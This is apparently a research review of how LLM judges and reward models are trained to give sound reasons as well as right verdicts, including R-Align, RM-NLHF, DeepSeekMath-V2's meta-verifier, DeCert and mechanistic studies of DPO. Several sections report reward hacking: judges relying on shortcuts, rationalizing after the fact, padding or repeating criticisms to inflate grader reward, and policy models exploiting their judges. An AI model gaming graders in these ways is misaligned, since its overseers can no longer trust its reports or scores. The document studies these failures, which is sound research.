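GRPO compares each reward with the average. Let s be the share of sound rationales, h_s the rate at which they lead to the right verdict and h_u the same rate for unsound ones. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average push on each kind is

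- sound: (1 − s)(h_s − h_u)
- unsound: −s(h_s − h_u)

In the example, these are +0.18 and −0.27. Both depend on the difference between the two hit rates, here 0.45, because training measures only the verdict.

Unsound rationales can rely on a good shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer on data where the longer answer usually wins. If these rationales are right 90% of the time, the pushes shrink to +0.02 and −0.03, a ninth of their previous size. Dividing by the standard deviation restores some of the signal, but it is still five to six times weaker than before. The penalty does little to discourage the shortcut, and 39% of the rewarded rationales are now unsound.

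Hit rates may well differ only slightly on real preference data. In the Qwen team's comparison of existing models, o3-mini had almost the same accuracy as o3 but a rationale consistency nearly 50% lower. People's choices also depend on taste, so even a careful judge won't predict them 95% of the time. Careful checking should help more on maths problems with one right answer.

This calculation explains why reasons might improve slowly, but not why they got worse. As long as sound rationales lead to the right verdict more often than unsound ones, training should favour them, however weakly. Training would favour unsound rationales on average only if they led to the right verdict more often.

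That could happen in at least two ways. The labels might reward the shortcut directly, for example if people preferred longer answers even when they contained an error. Or the network might already recognise the better answer before it writes anything, so that writing a careful rationale could introduce a mistake. Suppose the network's initial verdict is right 85% of the time and vague praise leaves it unchanged, but errors in written checks lower the rate to 80%. Training on verdicts would then favour the vague praise.

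The Qwen team gives a similar explanation. It says the judge drops laborious checking because checking is only weakly connected with the reward, and easier cues get almost as much reward. But GRPO's reward doesn't penalise effort, so a shortcut that gets slightly less reward wouldn't make the judge switch on average. Unless the shortcut gets more, something else has to push the judge away from checking, such as updates on one judgement changing the wording of others.

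### What the measures miss

A sound reason gets no credit if it isn't on the experts' reference list. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the judge compares two lists of moves for a video-game character. The experts complained that Response B got the name of the setting wrong, formatted its list inconsistently and left out a section on unique abilities. After training on verdicts, the judge pointed out two real spelling mistakes in Response B, "novelists" for "movelist" and "Valcia" for "Valencia". The judge scored zero because neither was on the experts' list.

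The same judge also said that Response A included all the required sections, and it named the one on unique abilities. The experts had made nearly the same point when they complained that Response B left that section out, but the judge got no credit for this reason either. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only faults when making the lists, so a judge gets less credit for praising the better response than for criticising the worse one. One-sided praise more than tripled during training, so part of the fall in rationale consistency may come from this change in phrasing. The change can't explain why far fewer reasons cited evidence, since praise can cite evidence too.

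The choice of matcher seems to matter little. When the team scored several models with both Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, the average scores were nearly identical. This shows that the measure is repeatable, but both matchers followed the same strict instructions and could make the same mistakes. The team also checked 93 of GPT-5's lists by hand, but this tests only whether the lists are faithful to the experts' comments, so it doesn't establish that the matching is fair.

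It is also hard to say what a good score would be. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4, which the team takes as a sign that the models could improve a lot. But two careful people often give different reasons for the same choice, so we would need to compare one expert's reasons with another's to know how bad 0.4 is.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, but think this matters little in practice because strong models rarely fail their test. GPT-5 in thinking mode had a spurious correctness of 3% to 12% on the three benchmarks. This is a good reply to the claim that the test is far too strict, but it doesn't rule out bias, since strong models might share habits that the experts don't. Gemini 3 Pro also has an unfair advantage because it writes the reference. On PPE-Preference, it chose the right response only 63% of the time,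 but when it did, its reasons failed the test in just 1.6% of cases, as one would expect given that advantage.

Lai and colleagues compared Gemini's decisions with people's on the rationales for 53 correct verdicts from HelpSteer3, and the F1 score was 0.90. If about 60% of the rationales were acceptable, as in the full benchmark, a matcher that accepted every one would score 0.75. All 53 rationales came from the 14-billion-parameter judge before it trained on verdicts, so the check doesn't cover the style of reasons it wrote afterwards.

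These weaknesses affect the absolute scores more than the changes in scores. A reference list that misses some valid reasons does so both before and after training, so much of the error should cancel out. The rise in spurious correctness for the 14-billion-parameter judge is therefore better evidence than its final level. A change in the judge's style can still bias the comparison, as it may have done with one-sided praise.

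### Do the written reasons produce the verdict?

Both measures compare one text with another, so neither shows whether the judge reached its verdict because of the reasons it wrote. A judge might choose an answer because it is longer and then find a real error to mention. It would score well on both measures but could fail when the longer answer is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that trained judges' verdicts don't depend much on the reasons they write. Neither the Salesforce judge nor Con-J needed rationales to compare answers accurately. When the Qwen team gave 80% of the reward for the reasons, 16.5% of the judge's rationales contradicted its verdict.

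In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, learning to write reasons helped the judge resist a shortcut. They had GPT-4o rewrite maths answers so that, in part of the training data, right answers were conversational and wrong ones formal. Then they tested the judges on answers with the styles reversed. Once more than 20% of the training data had this bias, a version of Con-J trained without rationales did much worse than the full version. When they made right answers longer instead, the same gap appeared above 33%. But this compares two judges with different training, so it doesn't show that the reasons in any one judgement determined its verdict. Training on rationales could have changed how the network processes the answers, even if it then chooses without using the rationale it writes.

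Ye and colleagues also gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained Qwen2 model, which then chose the right answer more often. Rationales from more thoroughly trained versions of Con-J helped more, and the best ones helped about as much as GPT-4o's. But a rationale that calls one answer incomplete also reveals which answer the judge chose, so the untrained model could have copied that verdict without following the argument.

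A more direct test would change only the rationale. For the soldiers' problem, a researcher could stop the judge just before its verdict, replace "Answer 1 has 1,400 left" with the same accusation against Answer 2, and let it finish. If the verdict switches, the judge is using the rationale; if it doesn't, the judge is relying on something else, which could be its own reading of the answers or a shortcut. Running the test before and after training on verdicts would show whether that training makes the verdict depend less on the rationale.

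The Qwen team calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety research, this term usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue a different goal later. The paper doesn't show that its judges have such a goal or intend to mislead anyone, and rewarding verdicts alone could produce the same poor reasons without any intention. The paper also uses "post-hoc rationalization", which fits better but still implies that the judge settles on its verdict before writing its reasons. Measuring rationale consistency can't establish whether the verdict comes first.

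## What changes when the reasons themselves are graded?

Judges give sounder reasons when training rewards the reasons as well as the verdict, and their verdicts often improve too. In the two main experiments, the judges' reasons matched the references better than before training, whereas verdict-only training mostly made the match worse. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better reasoning and how much from fitting what the grader rewards.

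### Two reward designs

Lai and colleagues keep the reward at 0 or 1 but make it harder to earn. Their method, R-Align, handles each comparison as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference rationale in advance, as it does for the tests of spurious correctness.
2. The judge writes its own rationale and verdict without seeing the reference.
3. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is 0.
4. If the verdict is right, a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, picks out the deciding reason in the reference and checks whether the judge's rationale names it. The reward is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

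Wang and colleagues at Qwen use a finer scale. Their judge lists its reasons from most to least important, and a second model matches them one to one with the experts' reasons, as it does when measuring rationale consistency. The reward is

R = R_outcome × (1/n) Σ_k P_k m_k

R_outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of expert reasons. m_k is 1 if the judge's kth reason matches an expert's and 0 otherwise. P_k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. The part after R_outcome is called average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early.

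Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge gives three. If only the judge's first two reasons match the experts', average precision is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If only its last two match, average precision is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29. If none match, the reward is zero even though the verdict is right. The reasons o3-mini gave about the advertisements would earn zero.

Both designs can turn a right verdict with a bad reason into a negative example. Suppose six of eight judgements of the same input reach the right verdict, but two of those six miss the deciding reason. If only verdicts count, GRPO gives all six a weight of +0.58. With R-Align's reward, four judgements earn 1 and four earn 0, so GRPO's weights would be +1 and −1, and the two that miss the deciding reason would be penalised as much as the two with the wrong verdict. The judge can also learn from an input where all eight verdicts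 are right, as long as some of the reasons are better than others.

Under both designs, a judgement with sound reasons and the wrong verdict still earns nothing, such as the invented one that finds the subtraction error but attributes it to the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested whether such judgements should earn something. Their method, RM-NLHF, gives 1 for a right verdict plus a bonus if the judge's critique resembles a human one. When they also gave the bonus after wrong verdicts, average accuracy on seven test sets fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. (They print the first figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) They had already found that a wrong verdict almost always comes with a flawed critique, so there was little good reasoning to reward.

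Grading the reasons deals directly with shortcuts that usually give the right verdict. In the earlier calculation, sound rationales led to the right verdict 95% of the time and unsound ones 90%, so a reward for verdicts favoured the sound ones by only 0.05. Suppose the reward also requires approval from a grader that classifies nine rationales in ten correctly. Sound rationales are then rewarded 0.95 × 0.9 = 86% of the time and unsound ones 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, a difference of 0.77. But if the judge learns to write unsound rationales that fool the grader 80% of the time, they are rewarded in 72% of cases and the difference shrinks to about 0.14. The method therefore depends on how accurately the grader classifies the rationales that the judge writes late in training.

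### Sounder reasons, and usually better verdicts

The table compares R-Align with the same judges trained on verdicts alone. Lower spurious correctness is better.

| Judge and benchmark | Spurious correctness, untrained | Spurious correctness, verdict reward | Spurious correctness, R-Align | Right verdicts, verdict reward | Right verdicts, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
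| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 24.6 | 25.9 | 21.7 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| 8B, PPE-Preference | 45.2 | 47.4 | 34.9 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 20.1 | 29.0 | 14.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 36.9 | 45.7 | 26.9 | 65.7 | 65.7 |

R-Align reduced spurious correctness to below the untrained level every time, and the larger judge improved most. Verdicts hardly changed, except the larger judge's on RewardBench 2. Even after this training, more than a quarter of the larger judge's right verdicts on two of the benchmarks came with reasons that did not match the reference.

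An outside test suggests that better reasons don't make the smaller R-Align judge more accurate. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared this 8-billion-parameter judge with one they had trained from the same Qwen3-8B model on verdict labels alone. R-Align scored 72.8% on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges can detect subtle differences between answers, and the verdict-only judge scored 73.5%. The two judges learned from different data by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

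The Qwen team changed only the reward between its two versions, and the effects on the reasons were large.

| Measure | Untrained | Verdict reward | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that cite evidence (%) | 93.6 | 45.4 | 98.7 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing (%) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

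On HelpSteer3, which supplied the training data, the judge recovered many more of the experts' reasons than it had before training. In creative writing, the new reward prevented the decline, but the judge did barely better than the untrained model.

The verdicts improved more clearly than R-Align's did. On JudgeBench, a test of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 82.0% for a 30-billion-parameter judge and from 70.0% to 79.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger judge got 22 more of the 350 comparisons right, including 12 in knowledge and 8 in code. On RM-Bench, the gains were 2.2 and 3.1 points.

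During training, the two versions chose the right response about equally often. The judge whose reasons were graded did better only on other benchmarks, as we would expect if the verdict-only judge had relied on cues that work mainly on HelpSteer3. This is probably the best evidence that grading the reasons teaches something about judging, because a judge can't get a JudgeBench verdict right merely by using the experts' phrases.

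When the Qwen team rewarded their judge only for its reasons, it wrote reasons that scored well and then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Multiplying the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict leaves the judge with no reward for doing this, but it still doesn't require the verdict to follow from the reasons.

None of these results isolates the effect of the penalty. Grading the reasons removes lucky judgements from the positive examples and adds them to the negative ones, and either change could explain the improvement. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving lucky judgements zero weight, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them.

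### Penalising invented flaws

A judge that grades mathematical proofs can also give a flawed proof the low score it deserves but justify the score with a flaw that doesn't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that training on scores alone doesn't prevent this, because the judge, which the paper calls a verifier, can earn the full reward while inventing problems.

Their verifier lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians supplied the correct scores. To check the listed problems, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses. It assesses whether the problems exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward is then

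R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

Here s′ is the verifier's score for the proof, s is the mathematicians' score, R_format is 1 if the output has the required format, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Suppose a proof deserves 0. A verifier that scores it 0 because of an invented flaw gets 1 × 0 = 0, while one that finds a real flaw but scores the proof 0.5 could still get up to 0.5. A verifier therefore loses less reward for misjudging how serious a real error is than for making one up.

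The average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Reasons can therefore improve without the verdicts becoming more accurate. Training on verdicts alone tends to do the reverse. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and its ratings were also part of the reward. The verifier may have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, as well as to avoid inventing flaws.

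Human judgements give Shao and colleagues' findings some independent support. They later labelled new proofs automatically by generating many analyses of each proof and checking those analyses with meta-verification. They found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. According to human graders, the model they trained with the verifier's scores solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This result shows that the whole system worked, but it doesn't measure how much the meta-verifier contributed.

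This approach doesn't need a reference rationale for each proof, because checking whether a stated flaw exists is easier than finding every flaw. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) does use a reference. Its meta-verifier compares the errors a verifier reports with those that experts marked in the same proof, and is prompted not to regrade the proof.

### Using the judges to train other models

Matching a reference is an indirect test of a judge's reasons. A more practical test is to train another model with the judge's verdicts as the reward and see whether that model improves. If the judge relies on shortcuts, it should eventually reward answers that exploit them.

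Lai and colleagues tried this with two existing judges, RRM-32B and a Qwen3-14B they hadn't trained as a judge. The two were within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on all three benchmarks, but RRM-32B's spurious correctness was 16 to 26 points higher. Each judge then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B, which earned +1 when the judge preferred its answer to a fixed one and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily with both judges, but on outside benchmarks the model trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

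This is good evidence that accuracy on standard benchmarks can hide an important difference between judges. It is weaker evidence that unsound reasons caused the collapse, because the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training.

Lai and colleagues trained some of the judges themselves, and these can be compared more closely. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on eight benchmarks after training with each judge. Its average before training was 53.9.

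| Judge that supplied the reward | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

R-Align gave the best result at both sizes, a little over two points above the judges trained only on verdicts. Some of that gain came from benchmarks with checkable answers. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the model scored 64.2% on AIME 2025 after training with R-Align and 58.3% after training with the verdict-only judge. It had scored 67.6% before training with either judge, so both lowered its maths score, but R-Align lowered it less.

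The middle row doesn't fit well with the idea that unsound reasons make a bad training signal. Verdict training had raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness by seven to nine points, yet the model trained with that judge did slightly better than the model trained with the untrained judge. Either the judge's better verdicts made up for its worse reasons, or differences this small are mostly noise.

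Lai and colleagues also correlated the trained models' average scores with two measures of their judges. The correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the share of right verdicts with matching reasons, and between 0.22 and 0.38 for verdict accuracy alone. But there were only seven judges, and RRM-32B's collapse strongly affects these results. When the correlations are recalculated from the published scores without RRM-32B, the one for accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.37 to 0.81. The measure that counts reasons still predicts the scores better, at 0.90, but by a much smaller margin.

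The Qwen team used its 30-billion-parameter judges to train a model, then tested that model on Arena Hard v2, where another language model compares answers. Grading the judge's reasons raised the score from 62.0% to 69.1% on creative writing and from 19.1% to 21.2% on hard prompts, though the second gain is within the margin of error. In creative writing, the judge's rationale consistency was no better than the untrained judge's but well above that of the judge trained only on verdicts, so perhaps avoiding that judge's decline was enough to produce the gain.

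In a similar comparison by the RM-NLHF team, models trained by the judge with graded critiques won 52% of matchups against models trained by a verdict-only judge and lost 39%. They also gave shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the difference.

Tests like these have a serious weakness, because a model can learn to exploit whatever the judges have in common. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained models with judges that reason at length, and found that a model's very high scores came from exploiting the judges rather than from better answers. These scores carried over to Arena-Hard, which used a different judge and different prompts. A win rate judged by a language model is therefore weaker evidence than a maths or coding score, and people should read some of the winning answers.

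The same work also shows that we can learn little about a judge from its agreement with the gold-standard judge on a fixed test set. One judge scored answers without reasoning but used rubrics written by the gold-standard judge. Its agreement with that judge was 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, slightly above the 89.3 of a judge that reasoned at length. Models trained with the first judge soon got lower scores from the gold-standard judge, while those trained with the second kept getting high scores from it, partly by exploiting it.

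### Does the judge learn to reason or to please the grader?

The reference reasons come from people or from a stronger model, so a judge could get a higher reward by copying their vocabulary and usual complaints. If experts often say that an answer ignores the instructions, a judge that always says this will sometimes match them without checking anything.

RM-NLHF compares its judge's wording with that of a judge trained only on verdicts. Its judge used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less. It also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. The paper takes this as a sign of more precise feedback, which is plausible because a judge repeating a few stock criticisms wouldn't need so many words. But a reward for matching human critics would favour the critics' words whether or not the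 judge had found the faults those words describe.

A better test is whether the critiques help somebody fix an answer. The team gave critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to make only the changes they called for. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 automatically checked programming problems, the revised answers passed 87.2% of the time with the new judge's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's, a difference of about eight problems. Gemini may have fixed errors that the critiques didn't mention, but it could do that with either judge's critiques.

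The judge also learned to game the grader. When the RM-NLHF team rewarded recall, the share of human criticisms that the judge's critique covers, the judge wrote too many criticisms. The team switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the judge's criticisms that match human ones. Late in training, the judge began repeating identical criticisms, and its reward for critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. The team then told the grader to check for repetition first.

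The Qwen team's reward has a similar gap. Average precision falls if unmatched reasons come before matched ones, but extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower it and might add a match. But this gap can't explain the rise in rationale consistency, because the team limited every judge to five reasons when measuring it.

Both main experiments used different graders for training and testing. The Qwen team trained with a small Qwen3 model and tested with DeepSeek-R1, while Lai and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B and tested with Gemini 3 Pro. The improvements therefore don't depend only on quirks of the training grader. However, Gemini also wrote R-Align's reference rationales for both training and testing, so the judge could have learned which kinds of reasons Gemini tends to give, and changing the grader doesn't rule that out.

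The Qwen team's creative-writing test comes closer, because different people wrote the reference reasons. The gain over the untrained judge shrank from 0.12 to 0.01. The judge evidently learned some things specific to HelpSteer3, but these could be its annotators' habits or real knowledge of how to check code and factual answers, which is less useful for judging a story.

Part of the gain may also come from distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output. The verdict-only judges received no information from expert reasons or Gemini's rationales, so the comparisons mix the effect of grading reasons with the effect of having more information. The transfer is narrower than in ordinary distillation, because a judge graded on its reasons never sees these references. It gets a single number for each judgement and can only strengthen reasons it already sometimes writes.

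The work on reasoning judges shows that access to a gold-standard judge's reasoning can matter a great deal. Some judges learned to imitate that reasoning before reinforcement learning, while others were trained only by reinforcement learning on the gold-standard judge's scores. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges, agreement with the gold-standard judge was 89.3 for those that had imitated its reasoning and 86.0 for the others. Only judges that had imitated the reasoning could train models that the gold-standard judge rated highly. Given how those models earned their ratings, the judges may have inherited the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning.

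### Comparing two right verdicts

A judge can also learn about reasons from pairs of its own judgements. *ReflectRM* (2026) trains a judge to choose the better of two analyses as well as the better of two responses. Sun and colleagues pair judgements that reach the same right verdict, so the verdict can't be what separates them. Their method, DeCert, doesn't use reference rationales at all. It scores each rationale on three questions:

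- Do its claims follow from the answers and from each other?
- Does it cover the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the rationale?
- Do its supported claims add up to the verdict?

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third. A rationale with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63. When all the judgements of a comparison have the right verdict, the best rationale becomes the preferred example for DPO and the worst becomes the rejected one, provided the gap between them is large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were made this way.

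Adding these pairs raised the judge's agreement with human experts' reasons from 0.22 to 0.26, on a measure like the Qwen team's reward. The untrained judge scored 0.21. Because DeCert never used the experts' reasons, the judge can't have learned their vocabulary directly. But it may have learned another model's style, since GPT-4o wrote three of the eight judgements for each comparison and Qwen3-8B wrote the other five. If GPT-4o's rationales usually scored higher, many pairs trained the judge to write more like GPT-4o.

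Grading without a reference also makes the scores depend more on the grader's accuracy. On 49 critiques hand-labelled by the RM-NLHF team, GPT-5 mini judged 49% correctly by itself and 86% when it could compare them with human critiques. Answering DeCert's narrower questions may be easier than judging whether a whole critique is correct, but its scores still depend on language models.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether their judges' reasons depend on what the answers contain. In each of about 1,000 comparisons, they made a small edit that changed an important fact about one answer, then checked whether the assessment in the rationale changed. It did in 64.5% of cases for the untrained Llama judge and 88.9% after DeCert. For the Qwen judge, the share rose from 87.2% to 93.4%. The share of rationales that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from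 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen.

A judge that had learned only an expert's stock phrases should do badly on this test, because the same phrases would appear before and after the edit. The result is good evidence that the trained judges' reasons depend more on the answers. It doesn't show that the verdicts depend on the reasons, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the reasons reflect how the judge decides.

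## Is the bad habit gone from the model, or only from its usual output?

The bad habit is probably gone only from the model's usual output, if judges resemble the models whose internals researchers have examined. When DPO made language models write less toxic text, the parts of the network that had produced toxic words remained. It is less certain that a judge's bad habits survive in the same way.

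Saying that a habit is gone could mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The habit is rarer on familiar inputs | Counts before and after training, on new comparisons like the training data | The judge falls back on it elsewhere |
| It stays rare on unfamiliar inputs | Comparisons where the habit leads to the wrong verdict, including new tasks | The network still contains it, and some later change could bring it back |
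| The mechanism has gone from the network | The components that cause the habit, and proof that they no longer can | A second mechanism that nobody found produces the same habit |

STaR-DPO's gain on RewardBench's reasoning problems is relevant to the claim about unfamiliar inputs, but accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks doesn't show which habits changed. Endpoint probing gives another reason for caution, because the effect of DPO's rejected half on unfamiliar prompts reversed during training.

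### When the familiar cue points the wrong way

Ye and colleagues' experiment with biased maths data, described earlier, is a closer test because they planted the shortcut themselves. The cue was either conversational wording or length. To add length, they had GPT-4o summarise the right answer as a numbered list and attached the list to the end. They tested a scalar reward model as well as Con-J with and without rationales.

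When the cue pointed to the wrong answer, the scalar model and the version without rationales both held up worse than the full Con-J. Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. A judge that writes rationales has to learn to predict the rationale as well as the verdict, so the bias has less direct influence on the verdict. Con-J also keeps the language model's original output layer, while the scalar model has to learn a new one and may rely more on whatever the training data contains.

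One result supports the second explanation. Ye and colleagues used conversational wording as the cue in a third of the data, then looked at the reversed comparisons where Con-J did better than the scalar model. The untrained Qwen2 model got 85.6% of these right, compared with 49.8% of those where Con-J did worse. Much of Con-J's resistance therefore seems to come from knowledge it had before training.

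They also tested the judges on ordinary maths answers after training them on data in which every right answer had the added summary.

| Judge | Accuracy when the right answer is longer | Accuracy when it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Con-J | 68.0 | 58.7 |
| Con-J without rationales | 83.0 | 47.1 |

Length made a difference of 36 points for the judge without rationales and only 9 for Con-J. But Con-J may have relied less on length partly because it learned less overall. Suppose each judge picks the longer answer in some share of comparisons and judges the rest on their merits. Then the judge without rationales goes by length 36% of the time and is right in 74% of the other cases, while Con-J goes by length 9% of the time and is right in 65% of the others. The untrained model scored 63% on the main maths test, so on this assumption Con-J had learned little besides the length shortcut.

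Con-J had certainly learned the shortcut in its original form, because all the judges scored above 99% on the fully biased training data. But it may have learned a narrower version, such as looking for a numbered summary at the end, which ordinary long answers often lack. A habit can therefore look absent on a test that lacks the exact cue that triggers it.

These results don't show that a penalty removes a shortcut. Both versions of Con-J trained on wrong judgements as negative examples, so comparing them measures the effect of the rationales, not of penalising wrong judgements. Also, following the cue always gave the right verdict in the biased comparisons, so a judgement based on the cue would become a positive example and never be penalised.

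### Order and style

Training can penalize a judge for preferring whichever answer comes first. Ye and colleagues shuffled the two answers when they built the training prompts, so a judge that always picked the first one would be wrong about half the time, and each mistake could become a negative example. After training, Con-J chose the first and second answers about equally often, and reversing their order hardly affected its accuracy. But both results are averages, and a judge could change its verdict on many individual comparisons when the answers are swapped without changing either average.

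The Salesforce team found that, in the comparison of two sources of negatives described earlier, even the more consistent judge reversed its choice in about one in seven comparisons when the answers swapped places. We can therefore tell from ordinary benchmarks, without looking inside the network, that training hadn't eliminated the habit.

Wang and colleagues at Salesforce also ran their judges on EvalBiasBench, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges that have known biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

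| Judge | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, 70B | Right and wrong judgements | 85.0 |
| Salesforce, 12B | Right and wrong judgements | 82.5 |
| Salesforce, 8B | Right and wrong judgements | 85.0 |
| Con-J, 7B | Right and wrong judgements | 82.5 |
| Skywork-Critic, 70B | Right verdicts only | 92.5 |
| Skywork-Critic, 8B | Right verdicts only | 85.0 |
| OffsetBias, 8B | Right verdicts only | 87.5 |
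| Auto-J, 13B | Right judgements only | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o | Not a specialised judge | 76.3 |

The judges that trained on wrong judgements did well, but they had no advantage over Skywork-Critic and OffsetBias, which learned by SFT to output only a verdict. So a judge can resist these biases without a penalty or a written rationale. This seems to conflict with Con-J's result on biased data, where rationales helped. The most likely reason is that the training data matters more than the method. The researchers who built EvalBiasBench also built OffsetBias and trained it on examples meant to counter such biases.

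The scores are also less precise than they look. EvalBiasBench has only 80 comparisons, so the gap between the best Skywork judge and the largest Salesforce judge is six comparisons. Wang and colleagues ran the test twice, with the answers in each order, and reported the better run, which inflates the score of a judge with an order bias. If the right answer came first in 45 of the 80 comparisons, a judge that always chose the first answer would be reported at 56%, though its average over the two runs would be 50%. The table also has no scores for the Llama and NeMo models before Salesforce trained them, so it can't show that training reduced any bias.

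### Inside a network before and after DPO

Testing the claim about the mechanism requires examining the network's internals. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) did this for toxicity in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-2 medium, which was already old and very small at the time. They set out the idea that DPO bypasses a behaviour without erasing it, though the study is now mainly of historical interest.

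A language model's layers contain blocks of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. The key vector k determines which hidden embeddings h activate the neuron. The value vector v is what the neuron adds to the embedding when it is active, which makes some words more likely and others less. A block's output is

Σ_i g(k_i · h) v_i

where g is a function that stays close to zero when its input is negative.

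Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's final hidden embeddings, and it was right 94% of the time. They then looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe, and found that several of these promoted insults and swear words. To check that the neurons contributed to toxic text, they subtracted one neuron's value vector from the final embedding while the model generated text. The average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

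Next they trained the model with DPO, using harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences as the preferred responses and toxic ones as the rejected responses. The toxicity score fell to 0.208. But the network's weights had hardly changed, including the value vectors that promoted toxic words. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, where 1 means the direction is identical.

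The toxic neurons had become less active because earlier layers were now sending them different embeddings. Suppose k · h was 2 for one of these neurons before training and is −0.1 afterwards. The neuron now adds almost nothing, although its own two vectors haven't changed. Lee and colleagues found that tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to this shift. They describe the toxic ability as "bypassed", and confirmed that it was still available by making a small change to the trained network, without retraining it, which raised the toxicity score back to 0.458. Suppressed behaviour can therefore return, and the model's ordinary output may not show that this is possible.

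The similarity of the weights is weaker evidence than this recovery. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only slightly, even when it teaches a model something useful, so a similarity of 0.99 is compatible with real learning. The negatives were also unusually uniform, and much less varied than a judge's rejected rationales. Lee and colleagues produced them by steering GPT-2 towards toxicity with the same probe they had used to find the toxic neurons, so the pairs differed mainly along the direction the study measured.

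### More neurons than the toxic ones

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the study on four models and found that switching off the toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's effect. They used activation patching, setting selected neurons in the model from before DPO to their average activity after DPO, and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity appeared.

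| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons patched | All four helpful groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from small shifts throughout the network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the embedding away from toxicity, which outweighed the others' movement towards it. The neurons that reduced toxicity fall into four groups, depending on whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. GPT-2's scores differ from those in the earlier study because Yang and colleagues used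 a different toxicity classifier.

The success of patching all four groups isn't surprising, because Yang and colleagues selected only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction. The patched models' continuations also overlapped less with the original Wikipedia text than the DPO models' did, so some of the lower toxicity may reflect worse writing. The result is convincing evidence that DPO's effect is widespread, but not that the four groups are separate mechanisms.

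Their last experiment is the most relevant to whether a habit has gone. They reduced toxicity without changing any weights, by directly editing neurons' activity based on each neuron's direction relative to the probe. One setting lowered Llama's toxicity score to 0.183, below the 0.241 it reached with DPO, again with some loss of overlap with the original text. Bad output fell this much with the weights unchanged, so a large fall can't by itself show that training has removed what produced it.

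Yang and colleagues therefore correct the earlier account of which neurons matter but do not overturn its main conclusion. The value vectors in their models were also almost identical before and after DPO.

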